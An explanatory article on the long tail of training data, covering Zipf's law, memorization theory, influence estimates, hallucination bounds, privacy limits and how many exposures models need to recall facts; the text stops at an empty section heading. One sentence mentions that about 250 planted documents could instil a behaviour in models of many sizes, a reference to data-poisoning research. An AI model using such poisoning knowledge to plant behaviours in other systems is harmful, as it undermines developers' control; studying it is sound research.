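# How Rare Training Examples Shape What AI Models Know and Can Do

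## What is the long tail of training data, and how could rare examples matter more than their number suggests?

A large language model is a computer program that gets its abilities from text. Developers run trillions of words through it, and an automatic procedure adjusts it until it predicts those words well. The long tail of this text is the many facts, words and tasks that each appear rarely but together make up much of the whole. It is hard to say how much the tail contributes to a finished model, because models learn some behaviours from a few hundred documents among billions of words but fail to learn many rare facts well enough to use them. This matters to developers, who delete poor pages or documents on dangerous subjects from their training data and want to predict what the resulting model will know and be able to do.

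### How a language model learns from text

Training starts from a corpus, a collection of documents that developers gather mostly from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the opening "The capital of Luxembourg is", the model returns a probability for every token that could follow. The model is a neural network, which passes the input through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, and large models have billions or even trillions of them.

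The corpus already contains the true next token at every position, so every position can serve as a small test. The score on the test is the loss, $\ell = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The training software then computes the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

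$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla \ell$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Each training step averages the gradient over a large batch of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on its family of open models, describes the training of the largest model, which has about 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 updates. That is roughly 34 million tokens per update. If a 100-token passage holds the only mention of some fact, it supplies about one part in 340,000 of the text behind one update. If training passes over the corpus only once, the passage contributes to no other update.

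This long first stage is pretraining, and shorter stages follow it. The K2 Team continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage developers call mid-training. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by training it on sample instructions with good responses, on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked, and on problems whose answers a program can check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model family Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data, 150 billion of mid-training data and 45 billion of post-training data. Post-training therefore made up less than 1% of the total. If a fact that is rare in the world reaches a model at all, it will usually do so during pretraining.

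An *exposure* is one instance of the model being trained on a given fact or example. The *support* for a fact, rule or skill is the number or rate of training examples that provide evidence for it.

### Zipf's law, with numbers

Rank the words of a large text from commonest to rarest, and each word's frequency comes out roughly proportional to one over its rank. This is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. In its general form the item at rank $r$ has frequency

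$$f(r) = \frac{C}{r^{\alpha}}$$

with an exponent $\alpha$ near 1 for natural languages. The fit is loose at both ends, as Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, point out: the top few words run ahead of the curve, and the words that occur only once do not follow its smooth decline.

If mentions of a million items follow a power law with an exponent of 1, the top $k$ items receive a fraction $H_k / H_{1{,}000{,}000}$ of all mentions, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$. Since $H_{1{,}000}$ is about 7.49 and $H_{1{,}000{,}000}$ is about 14.39, the top 1,000 items receive about 52% of the mentions and the other 999,000 share about 48%. Now suppose we draw ten million mentions at random from this distribution.

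| Rank of item | Expected mentions | Chance of no mention at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 695,000 | effectively zero |
| 1,000 | 695 | effectively zero |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 500,000 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 50% |

The mean is ten mentions per item, but only about 7% of items have that many or more, so the mean is a poor guide to how often a typical item appears.

The near-even split between head and tail depends heavily on the exponent. With $\alpha = 1.2$ the top 1,000 items would take about 82% of the mentions, and with $\alpha = 0.8$ only about 21%. The split also depends on the rank at which the tail begins. In this example, the item at rank 1,001 belongs to the tail but still gets almost 700 mentions.

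Names in real corpora have the same lopsided pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models. Luxembourg is rare only by comparison, since millions of mentions are ample for learning its capital. The names that are hard to learn about appear many orders of magnitude less often.

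### Different things called rare

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge in the research they surveyed. One reason is that "rare" can describe quite different things.

Words are the simplest case. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested whether small language models preferred a sentence that used a word correctly to one that misused it. Other researchers had trained the models on 10 million or 100 million words. The team sorted the tested words by how often each occurred in training, from more than 512 times down to once. Scores fell steadily as words became rarer, and they differed far more between architectures on rare words than on common ones.

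A fact can be rare even if every word in it is common. A town and a surname may each appear thousands of times in the training data while only one page connects them. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) contrasts the colour of the sky, which many texts mention, with the house number of one John Doe. The number of times a person is mentioned is therefore only an upper limit on how often any one fact about that person is stated explicitly.

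Tasks can be rare too. A corpus may contain few worked examples of converting between two obscure units, or of comparing two countries by area. Some theories of training extend Zipf's law to tasks. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats next-token prediction as a large collection of separate skills, called quanta, whose frequencies of use follow a Zipf curve. On that assumption, repeated passes over the same corpus can't teach a model rare skills that are missing from the corpus.

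Whole types of document can also be scarce, such as texts in Amharic or the procedural rules of lower courts. Their style, vocabulary and content are then all scarce in the training data.

The size of a topic isn't enough to tell whether a given fact in it is rare. A scientific specialty with 10,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each would contain 100 million tokens, about one part in 150,000 of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Yet thousands of those papers may describe the same standard method, which gives it far more support than most facts about minor towns receive. The specialty also has its own long tail of rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts about scientific topics, assumes that a fact's frequency grows more slowly than the number of papers on its topic, because additional papers mostly introduce new facts rather than repeat old ones.

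Frequency does not show whether an example is correct, since a correct birth date and a mistyped one may each occur once. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue for distinguishing small categories, unusual but valid examples, and noise, because a model gains from learning unusual valid examples and loses from learning noise.

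### Three senses of "disproportionate", and the case against

Rare data could matter out of proportion in three senses, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

The simplest reason rare examples matter is their combined volume. Each tail item makes up a negligible share of the corpus, but in the worked example the tail accounts for 48% of all mentions. If users' questions followed the same distribution, a model that knew everything about the top 1,000 items and nothing else would fail on nearly half the questions. The tail's share is a property of the corpus and doesn't depend on whether a model learns any of the tail.

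Rare examples could also be irreplaceable. Deleting one of 10,000 pages that name the capital of France would change little, but deleting the only page that gives a house number would remove everything the model could have learned about that number. A training example's *influence* is how much a model's output on one input would change if that example were removed. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly different documents. For simple mathematics, a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same kind, and each document usually had less influence than it did for factual questions. Irreplaceable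 examples are therefore more likely for isolated facts than for procedures, which many texts demonstrate in different ways.

In the remaining sense, what matters is the count of relevant examples (how many there are) rather than their share (the fraction of the corpus they form). If a behaviour needs a fixed count, the share it needs shrinks towards zero as corpora grow. Experiments in which about 250 planted documents were enough to instil a behaviour in models of very different sizes suggest that this can happen. LongTail-Swap gives a milder hint, since models on average handled a word with a given count better after training on 100 million words than on 10 million, even though the word's share was ten times smaller. The larger corpus presumably taught the models more about the surrounding words, which made each exposure more useful.

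However, most rare items may have too few examples for a model to learn them at all. Badhe and colleagues call the mechanism gradient dilution. A fact's expected effect on the model's parameters is proportional to its frequency, and later updates from more common material can overwrite that effect. Strict proportionality somewhat overstates the disadvantage, because text the model already predicts well produces almost no gradient, while surprising text produces a large one. Rare facts are still at a disadvantage, as accuracy on factual questions correlates strongly with how often the entities involved appear together in the pretraining corpus.

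Chan and colleagues give an example of a task with too little support in the training data. They trained models of 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, including some sentences that correctly stated which of two countries was larger. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data, the models never learned the comparison and instead chose a country by its position in the question. At 0.1%, they learned the correct method after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000. If each sentence was about 20 tokens long, the 0.01% mixture still contained about 5,000 correct examples, far more than 250. Chan and colleagues interpret the result as a critical density. But they held the total amount of data fixed, so the number and share of correct examples rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

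The opposing possibility is that models learn little from most rare examples. This could be true even if half a corpus lay in the tail, so it is compatible with the bulk sense. Whether it conflicts with the other two senses varies by case, which is why the method of testing matters.

### How researchers test these claims

The approach that takes the least computing is to count mentions in an open corpus and compare the counts with what a model knows, though it can still take a lot. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) needed seven days on 16 computers to index 7.4 trillion tokens. They found that mention counts tracked a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's judgments of how popular an entity is, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. Among the least-mentioned entities the correlation was 0.31, so counts are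 much less informative about differences within the tail.

Counts can also be too low or too high. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that a search for an exact sentence gives a minimum, because it misses reprints with a different quotation mark or line break. A search for a name can count too many mentions, since "Buffalo" may mean the city or its football team, and it can also miss some, such as "the team" when that refers to the Buffalo Bills. To address both problems, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, linked 400 million mentions in English Wikipedia to more than 7 million entities. Even a perfect count would not show why a model answers correctly. In Chan and colleagues' data, larger countries are also mentioned more (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that always picked the more familiar name would often be right about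 which was larger in area without knowing any areas.

Retraining a model without the relevant documents gets closer to showing what causes it to know a fact. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model of 572 million parameters on Persian text from which they had removed 500 selected facts. In one version they deleted only sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact; in a stricter one they deleted every sentence that named the subject. A control version lost a comparable amount of random text but kept all the evidence for the facts. Deleting only the joint mentions did not eliminate the signal, so studies that count only such mentions may miss some of a fact's support. The main drawback of retraining is the compute it requires, which keeps most such experiments small.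 *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a variant that needs less compute, in which researchers restart from a saved intermediate version of a model, alter the data and rerun only a short stretch of training.

Researchers can also insert invented material into the training data, so that they know exactly how often each fact appears. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 2,048 fictional facts, including some about a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appears in varied documents a controlled number of times. Models that were not trained on the facts scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about them, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of insertions. This method is somewhat less realistic, because an invented company has no customers, rivals or history elsewhere in the corpus, whereas a real obscure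 company usually has a few indirect traces.

The last design estimates influence without retraining. The quantity of interest is the leave-one-out effect: the loss on a question $q$ after training without document $z$, minus the loss after training with it. Measuring that for every document would take one training run per document, so researchers approximate it, up to a scaling factor, with an influence function:

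$$I(z, q) = \nabla \ell_q^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell_z$$

The formula measures whether the document's gradient pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps on the question. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters, and it corrects for some directions affecting the loss more than others. The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models.

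*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked the method against retraining on small models, using grammatical patterns and facts that could be removed from the corpus. The highest-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact in question. Ruis and colleagues likewise found the answer among the 500 top-ranked documents for only 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. However, their sample covered a small part of the pretraining data and may often have lacked the decisive page. Leave-one-out scores can also miss the combined effect of redundant documents. If a hundred pages repeat a fact, each may score close to zero, although deleting all hundred would remove the fact from the model.

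## Why might a learner have to memorize examples it sees only once?

Memorization is a special case of influence, in which a training example affects the model's answer to that same example. A model has memorized an example if it gets it right only because the example was in the training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that an accurate learner has to memorize when data is long-tailed, because an algorithm that fails to memorize examples it sees only once will make more errors on new data than necessary.

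### Feldman's argument

The argument concerns classification, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations. For instance, pictures of birds divide into species, and pictures of each species divide into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky.

1. The labels of some subpopulations do not follow from the rest of the data. An algorithm can label them reliably only after training on at least one member.
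2. The algorithm does not know how common any particular subpopulation is. At most it knows the general shape of the frequencies, such as Zipf's law.
3. In a training set of $n$ examples from a long-tailed mixture, many subpopulations contribute exactly one example, a singleton.
4. Some singletons come from subpopulations so rare that they will almost never come up again. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$, which will probably recur in a test set of the same size.
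5. A single example is not enough to tell these cases apart. Memorizing a useless singleton does no harm in this model, while skipping a useful one costs accuracy on its whole subpopulation. The best policy is to memorize them all.

Feldman defines the memorization of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

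Here $A$ is the training algorithm, $S$ the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, and $h$ the resulting model. The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters. A value near 1 means the model gets the example right when trained on it and wrong when trained without it. The expected average memorization over a training set equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so a classifier with 100% accuracy in training and 75% on new data has an average memorization of about 0.25.

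The theorem puts a price on each singleton that the model gets wrong:

$$\text{error}(A) \;\geq\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons misclassified}]$$

The term $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data. It is usually well above zero, because some subpopulations never appear in training. The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once:

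$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation.

One of Feldman's example distributions makes the trade-off easy to calculate. With $n$ set to 1,000 and two possible labels, it gives these figures:

| | Moderately rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
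| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of all data | 50% | 50% |
| Expected singletons in training | 184 | 500 |
| Accuracy lost by guessing on those singletons | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

Almost all the benefit of memorizing the 684 singletons comes from 184 of them, but the algorithm can't identify which ones. On average, a singleton's subpopulation has a frequency of $\tau_1 \approx 0.27/n$. The best possible algorithm has an error of about 34%, and one that guesses on every singleton has an error of about 43%. For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and ten classes, Feldman calculates that guessing on singletons adds about 7 percentage points to an optimal error of about 15%.

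The result depends heavily on the subpopulations' frequencies. Suppose ten subpopulations at 5% each replaced the 500 moderately rare ones. The training set would still contain about 500 singletons, but memorizing all of them would gain only 0.025 points. Feldman proves more generally that if no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, failing to fit the singletons barely increases the error. Memorization therefore helps substantially only when a good part of the data lies in subpopulations just common enough to recur, as it does under Zipf's law.

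A singleton with a wrong label looks just like a rare valid one. If 10% of the singletons in the table had the wrong label, memorizing every label would still beat guessing, by 7.4 points instead of 9.2, so the best algorithm would memorize the errors too. But in a well-represented subpopulation, a wrong label contradicts many correct ones, and memorizing it can do harm.

Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so Feldman must also assume that fitting one example changes the model's answers on others from the same subpopulation. This assumption holds for methods that copy the label of the nearest training example and, under some conditions, for linear classifiers. Feldman argues only that it probably holds for deep neural networks, so experiments are needed to test it there.

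### What happens when researchers remove memorized examples

Measuring memorization directly from its definition would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead estimates it for every example at once, using thousands of image classifiers, each trained on a random 70% of the data. There were 2,000 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About 70% of the models had trained on any given image, and the rest had not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates how much the models memorize it. The difference between the same groups' accuracy on a test image estimates the training image's influence on that test image.

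On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. This modest difference of 0.8 points understates the value of useful rare images, because about a third of the randomly removed images were also highly memorized, and the memorized group included mislabelled images, whose removal should not lower accuracy.

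If the theory is right, some test images should depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 depended on just one training image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs. When they retrained models on CIFAR-100 without the training images in those pairs, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from the paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

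Part of this effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images in a pair were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those pairs contained images that looked alike but came from different series. MNIST had only 35 pairs, as expected for a dataset with little variety and many examples per class.

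Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran a similar test on text. They adapted a small pretrained language model to three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. The most memorized sentences tended to be unusual. Among negative review sentences, 36% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth were positive, compared with 23% overall. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples hurt performance more than removing random ones. For the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. With 1,821 test sentences, the difference is about 13 sentences.

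Zheng and Jiang scored memorization with influence functions, which are less reliable than retraining. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, that in deep networks these scores often correlate poorly with the true effect of leaving an example out. The removed sentences may therefore not have been the most memorized. The loss of accuracy is less in doubt, because Zheng and Jiang measured it by retraining five times.

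Results from these image classifiers may not carry over to large language models. Image classifiers typically make many passes over their data, until they fit nearly all of it, while a language model may process most passages only once. Feldman's theorem shows how much accuracy a model loses by failing to memorize a singleton, but it does not imply that training will succeed in memorizing it, and one small update among hundreds of thousands may not be enough. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the data do not determine the answer, so it applies much better to a stranger's birthday than to a sum, which a model can work out from a general rule (sometimes after first memorizing individual cases).

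### Singletons and hallucination

Language models also generate text, which raises the question of what they produce about things that never appeared in training. Singletons help here too, thanks to an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. An item of frequency $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Summing over all items and dividing by $n$ gives the expected share of draws that are singletons:

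$$\sum p(1-p)^{n-1} \;\approx\; \sum p(1-p)^{n}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the next draw comes from a subpopulation not yet in the sample, so the share of singletons in the sample estimates this chance. In the worked example above, 684 of the 1,000 training examples were singletons, and about 68% of future examples would come from subpopulations absent from training.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to put a lower limit on how often calibrated models hallucinate, or generate plausible but false statements. A model is calibrated if the statements it gives about the same probability are, taken together, as common in its output as in real text. New facts make up a certain share of real text, so statements outside the training data must make up a similar share of a calibrated model's output. For arbitrary facts, such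 as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, nothing in the data separates true new statements from false ones. Far more of the possible statements are false, so nearly all of that share consists of falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

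$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once, $\delta$ measures miscalibration, and $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). A birthday has 364 wrong answers. If $s$ were 20% in a dataset of 100 million birthday statements, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million statements, the minimum error rate falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no useful limit. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is barely above $s$, so for large datasets the bound is nearly as tight as possible.

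The singletons in this bound only indicate how many people's birthdays never appeared in the training data. A model could repeat every birthday it saw once and still invent birthdays for those people, so the bound doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong. Nor does it limit errors on facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala give the example of article titles, which tend to recur in many reference lists, so models that invent them must do so for some other reason, such as limited capacity. How many exposures real models need before they can recall a fact has to be measured.

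The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each fact has only one possible wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more realistic conditions to make hallucination worse, so these simplifications do little to weaken the lower limit. Calibration is the more important condition. Pretraining encourages it, because a miscalibrated model (one with a nonzero $\delta$) could lower its loss by rescaling some of its probabilities. Post-training can undo it, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

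Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify some weaknesses in Kalai and Vempala's framework. It has no independent notion of truth, since it counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training data could have produced. It also treats all statements outside the training data as equally likely to be true, although a person's name may be evidence of their nationality or age. And one version of the original bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the corpus is large enough, which might suggest that more data could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava prove a replacement that does not weaken with corpus size. It depends on innovation, the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. Within the framework, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, so giving up calibration helps only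 if the model also stops making new statements.

Other formal models lead to different conclusions. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses a theory in which an algorithm receives example strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only valid strings. For any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm succeeds after finitely many errors. This does not contradict the singleton bound, because the algorithm doesn't have to match the frequencies of real text. The result confirms that the bound comes from requiring a model to predict text well, rather than from generation itself.

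### Combining things that appeared once

In Feldman's theory, a memorized example helps with new examples like it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that it can also help with combinations that never occurred in training. Their theorem concerns a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the features present in an example. Some features are common and many are rare, and there are more features than training examples.

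Learning the weights is like working out prices from receipts. If the prices of bread and milk are known from other receipts, one receipt for bread, milk and saffron gives the price of saffron. A receipt with two unfamiliar spices gives only their combined price. Zhou and colleagues prove that, when feature frequencies fall off steeply enough, most rare features occur in an example with no other rare feature, so a model that fits its training data recovers the weights of those features. It can then handle a new example that contains several of these features. If the training labels are noisy, each feature that appeared once adds an error about as large as the noise.

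However, the theorem applies only if the frequencies fall off faster than they do for words. It requires a power-law exponent above 1 for noiseless data and above 2 for noisy data, whereas natural languages have an exponent near 1. In simulations with an exponent of 1, errors rose because rare features more often appeared in the same example.

The researchers then tested neural networks on addition. Each example was a set of three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to predict the sum of the digits. Small digits were common in training and 9 was the rarest. Every test example used new images and included a 9, usually in a combination that had never occurred in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well. A network that processed the three images together, as if they were the colour channels of one picture, did much worse.

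For a stricter test, Zhou and colleagues took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten symbols from many alphabets. They gave each character a value from 0 to 9 and put a single image of it into one training example. Each test example contained two of these images. They also trained versions with strong weight decay, a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero and discourages memorization.

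| How the network handles the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorization helped only in networks built to process the images separately. The network that processed them together fitted its training data about as well, with a training loss of 0.002, but could not use what it had memorized in a new combination. The test also reused the same ten images, so it shows that a network can recombine a memorized image but does not show whether it can recognize a new drawing of the character. Strong weight decay affects everything a network learns, so the loss of memorization may not explain the whole difference between the columns. Zhou and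 colleagues add that memorization can harm composition if a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to coincide with an unrelated one.

### The cost of limiting what one example can do

Some training methods limit how much a model can depend on any single example. The best-known guarantee of this kind is differential privacy, which protects people whose records are in the training data. It ensures that changing one example changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a very small allowance, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise.

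Such a guarantee directly limits memorization. Feldman shows that if the rest of the data give no clue to a singleton's label, the chance of getting it right is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance of guessing it, ignoring the small allowance. Each additional example that supports the same answer raises the limit by another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. For birthdays, where a guess is right one time in 365, a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 1$ gives the following limits.

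| Training examples that state the birthday | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 6 or more | no limit |

Almost all of the loss is therefore in the tail. When $\varepsilon = 6$, the formula sets no limit even for a single exposure, so how much a model must lose depends on how strict the guarantee is.

The same reasoning implies that limiting memorization affects groups of people unequally. Feldman compares two groups with equally varied data, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Halving the algorithm's ability to memorize lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed this pattern in experiments that Feldman cites, where differentially private training reduced accuracy more for groups with less data. Compressing a model or regularizing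 it heavily can have similar effects because these methods also restrict memorization.

In 2017 results that Feldman cites, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Feldman expected better techniques to close some of the gap, but on long-tailed data the rest would remain under any technique that gave the same privacy guarantee. The guarantee applies whatever an example contains, so if a patient's address and a harmless fact about a village each appear in only one document, protecting the address also means losing the fact.

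## How often must a fact appear before a model can recall it?

Small models can learn invented facts from 10 to 100 exposures, but accuracy on trivia questions keeps rising until thousands of documents mention the answer. These figures differ partly because researchers count different things and partly because a model can store a fact without being able to produce it when asked.

### Counts from real corpora

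Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large sets of factual questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to database entries, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a 128-core computer.

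The counts are rough because many matching documents don't contain the fact itself. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents by only one of the two names, such as Dante or Florence, predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, these single-name counts did not correlate with accuracy.

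In the main result, the largest model in BLOOM, a family of open models from the BigScience project, answered more TriviaQA questions correctly when there were more relevant documents. The 176-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of documents went from 10 to 10,000, or about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If each tenfold increase added the same amount, an extra document in the range from 10 to 100 raised accuracy, on average, a hundred times as much as one in the range from 1,000 to 10,000.

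Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring how often human annotators agreed on the answers. Agreement was highest for the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so these questions are not unusually confusing or badly labelled. But the comparison does not show that rare facts are as easy to remember as common ones, because the annotators could read the background text.

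The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model of the same size on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had had few. The original model already got most of the rare questions wrong, so its accuracy on them had little room to fall, and the small change doesn't show that rare documents are unimportant. The experiment is good evidence that models learn common facts from the documents that mention them, although the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for some of the drop. It provides very little evidence about rare facts that a better model would have learned.

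### Counts of invented facts

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 fictional people into educational web text, for a total of a billion tokens. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. The number of biographies per person was a power of two, from 1 to 256. A model of about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts with eight exposures or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

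That range varies between experiments. When Lu and Zhang trained on biographies alone, the curve was steepest at 2 to 4 exposures by the end of training, compared with about 32 in web text. Competition from other text probably explains much of the difference, though the runs also differed in length and vocabulary. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* reports that, in the experiments with fictional companies described earlier, models with 360 million parameters improved quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

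Overcounting may partly explain why BLOOM's accuracy keeps improving up to 10,000 documents. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that counts from real corpora are too high, because a document can mention an entity without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues' check supports this, but it implies that the counts are on average about three times too high, which is too little to explain a gap between 100 and 10,000. The overcount may be worse for famous names, which appear together in documents for many other reasons. The tests also differ. Lu and Zhang prompted their models with the opening of a sentence from training, whereas a trivia question may not resemble anything in the corpus.

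Variety of wording matters too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching facts to models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the models trained on repeated copies of one statement, their answers were often only approximately right, and accuracy was 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. This weakness appeared when a question required the model to apply the fact or combine it with another. Models trained on varied questions and paraphrases were better able to use the facts, even though they saw no examples of facts being used in these ways. A hundred copies of one press release therefore teach a fact less well than a hundred independent mentions.

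Average loss can hide how well a model is learning rare facts. Lu and Zhang mainly compared ordinary 16-bit arithmetic with a 4-bit format that needs less computation. In web text, the 4-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss was only about 2% higher. In the biographies-only runs, it needed 1.3 times as many, with a loss 0.5% higher. Half of the fact-stating tokens in those runs were about people with 256 biographies, whom both models had learned. The 4-bit model's loss on all fact-stating tokens was 0.32 higher when every fact was weighted equally, but only 0.04 higher when facts were weighted by frequency.

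### What happens between exposures

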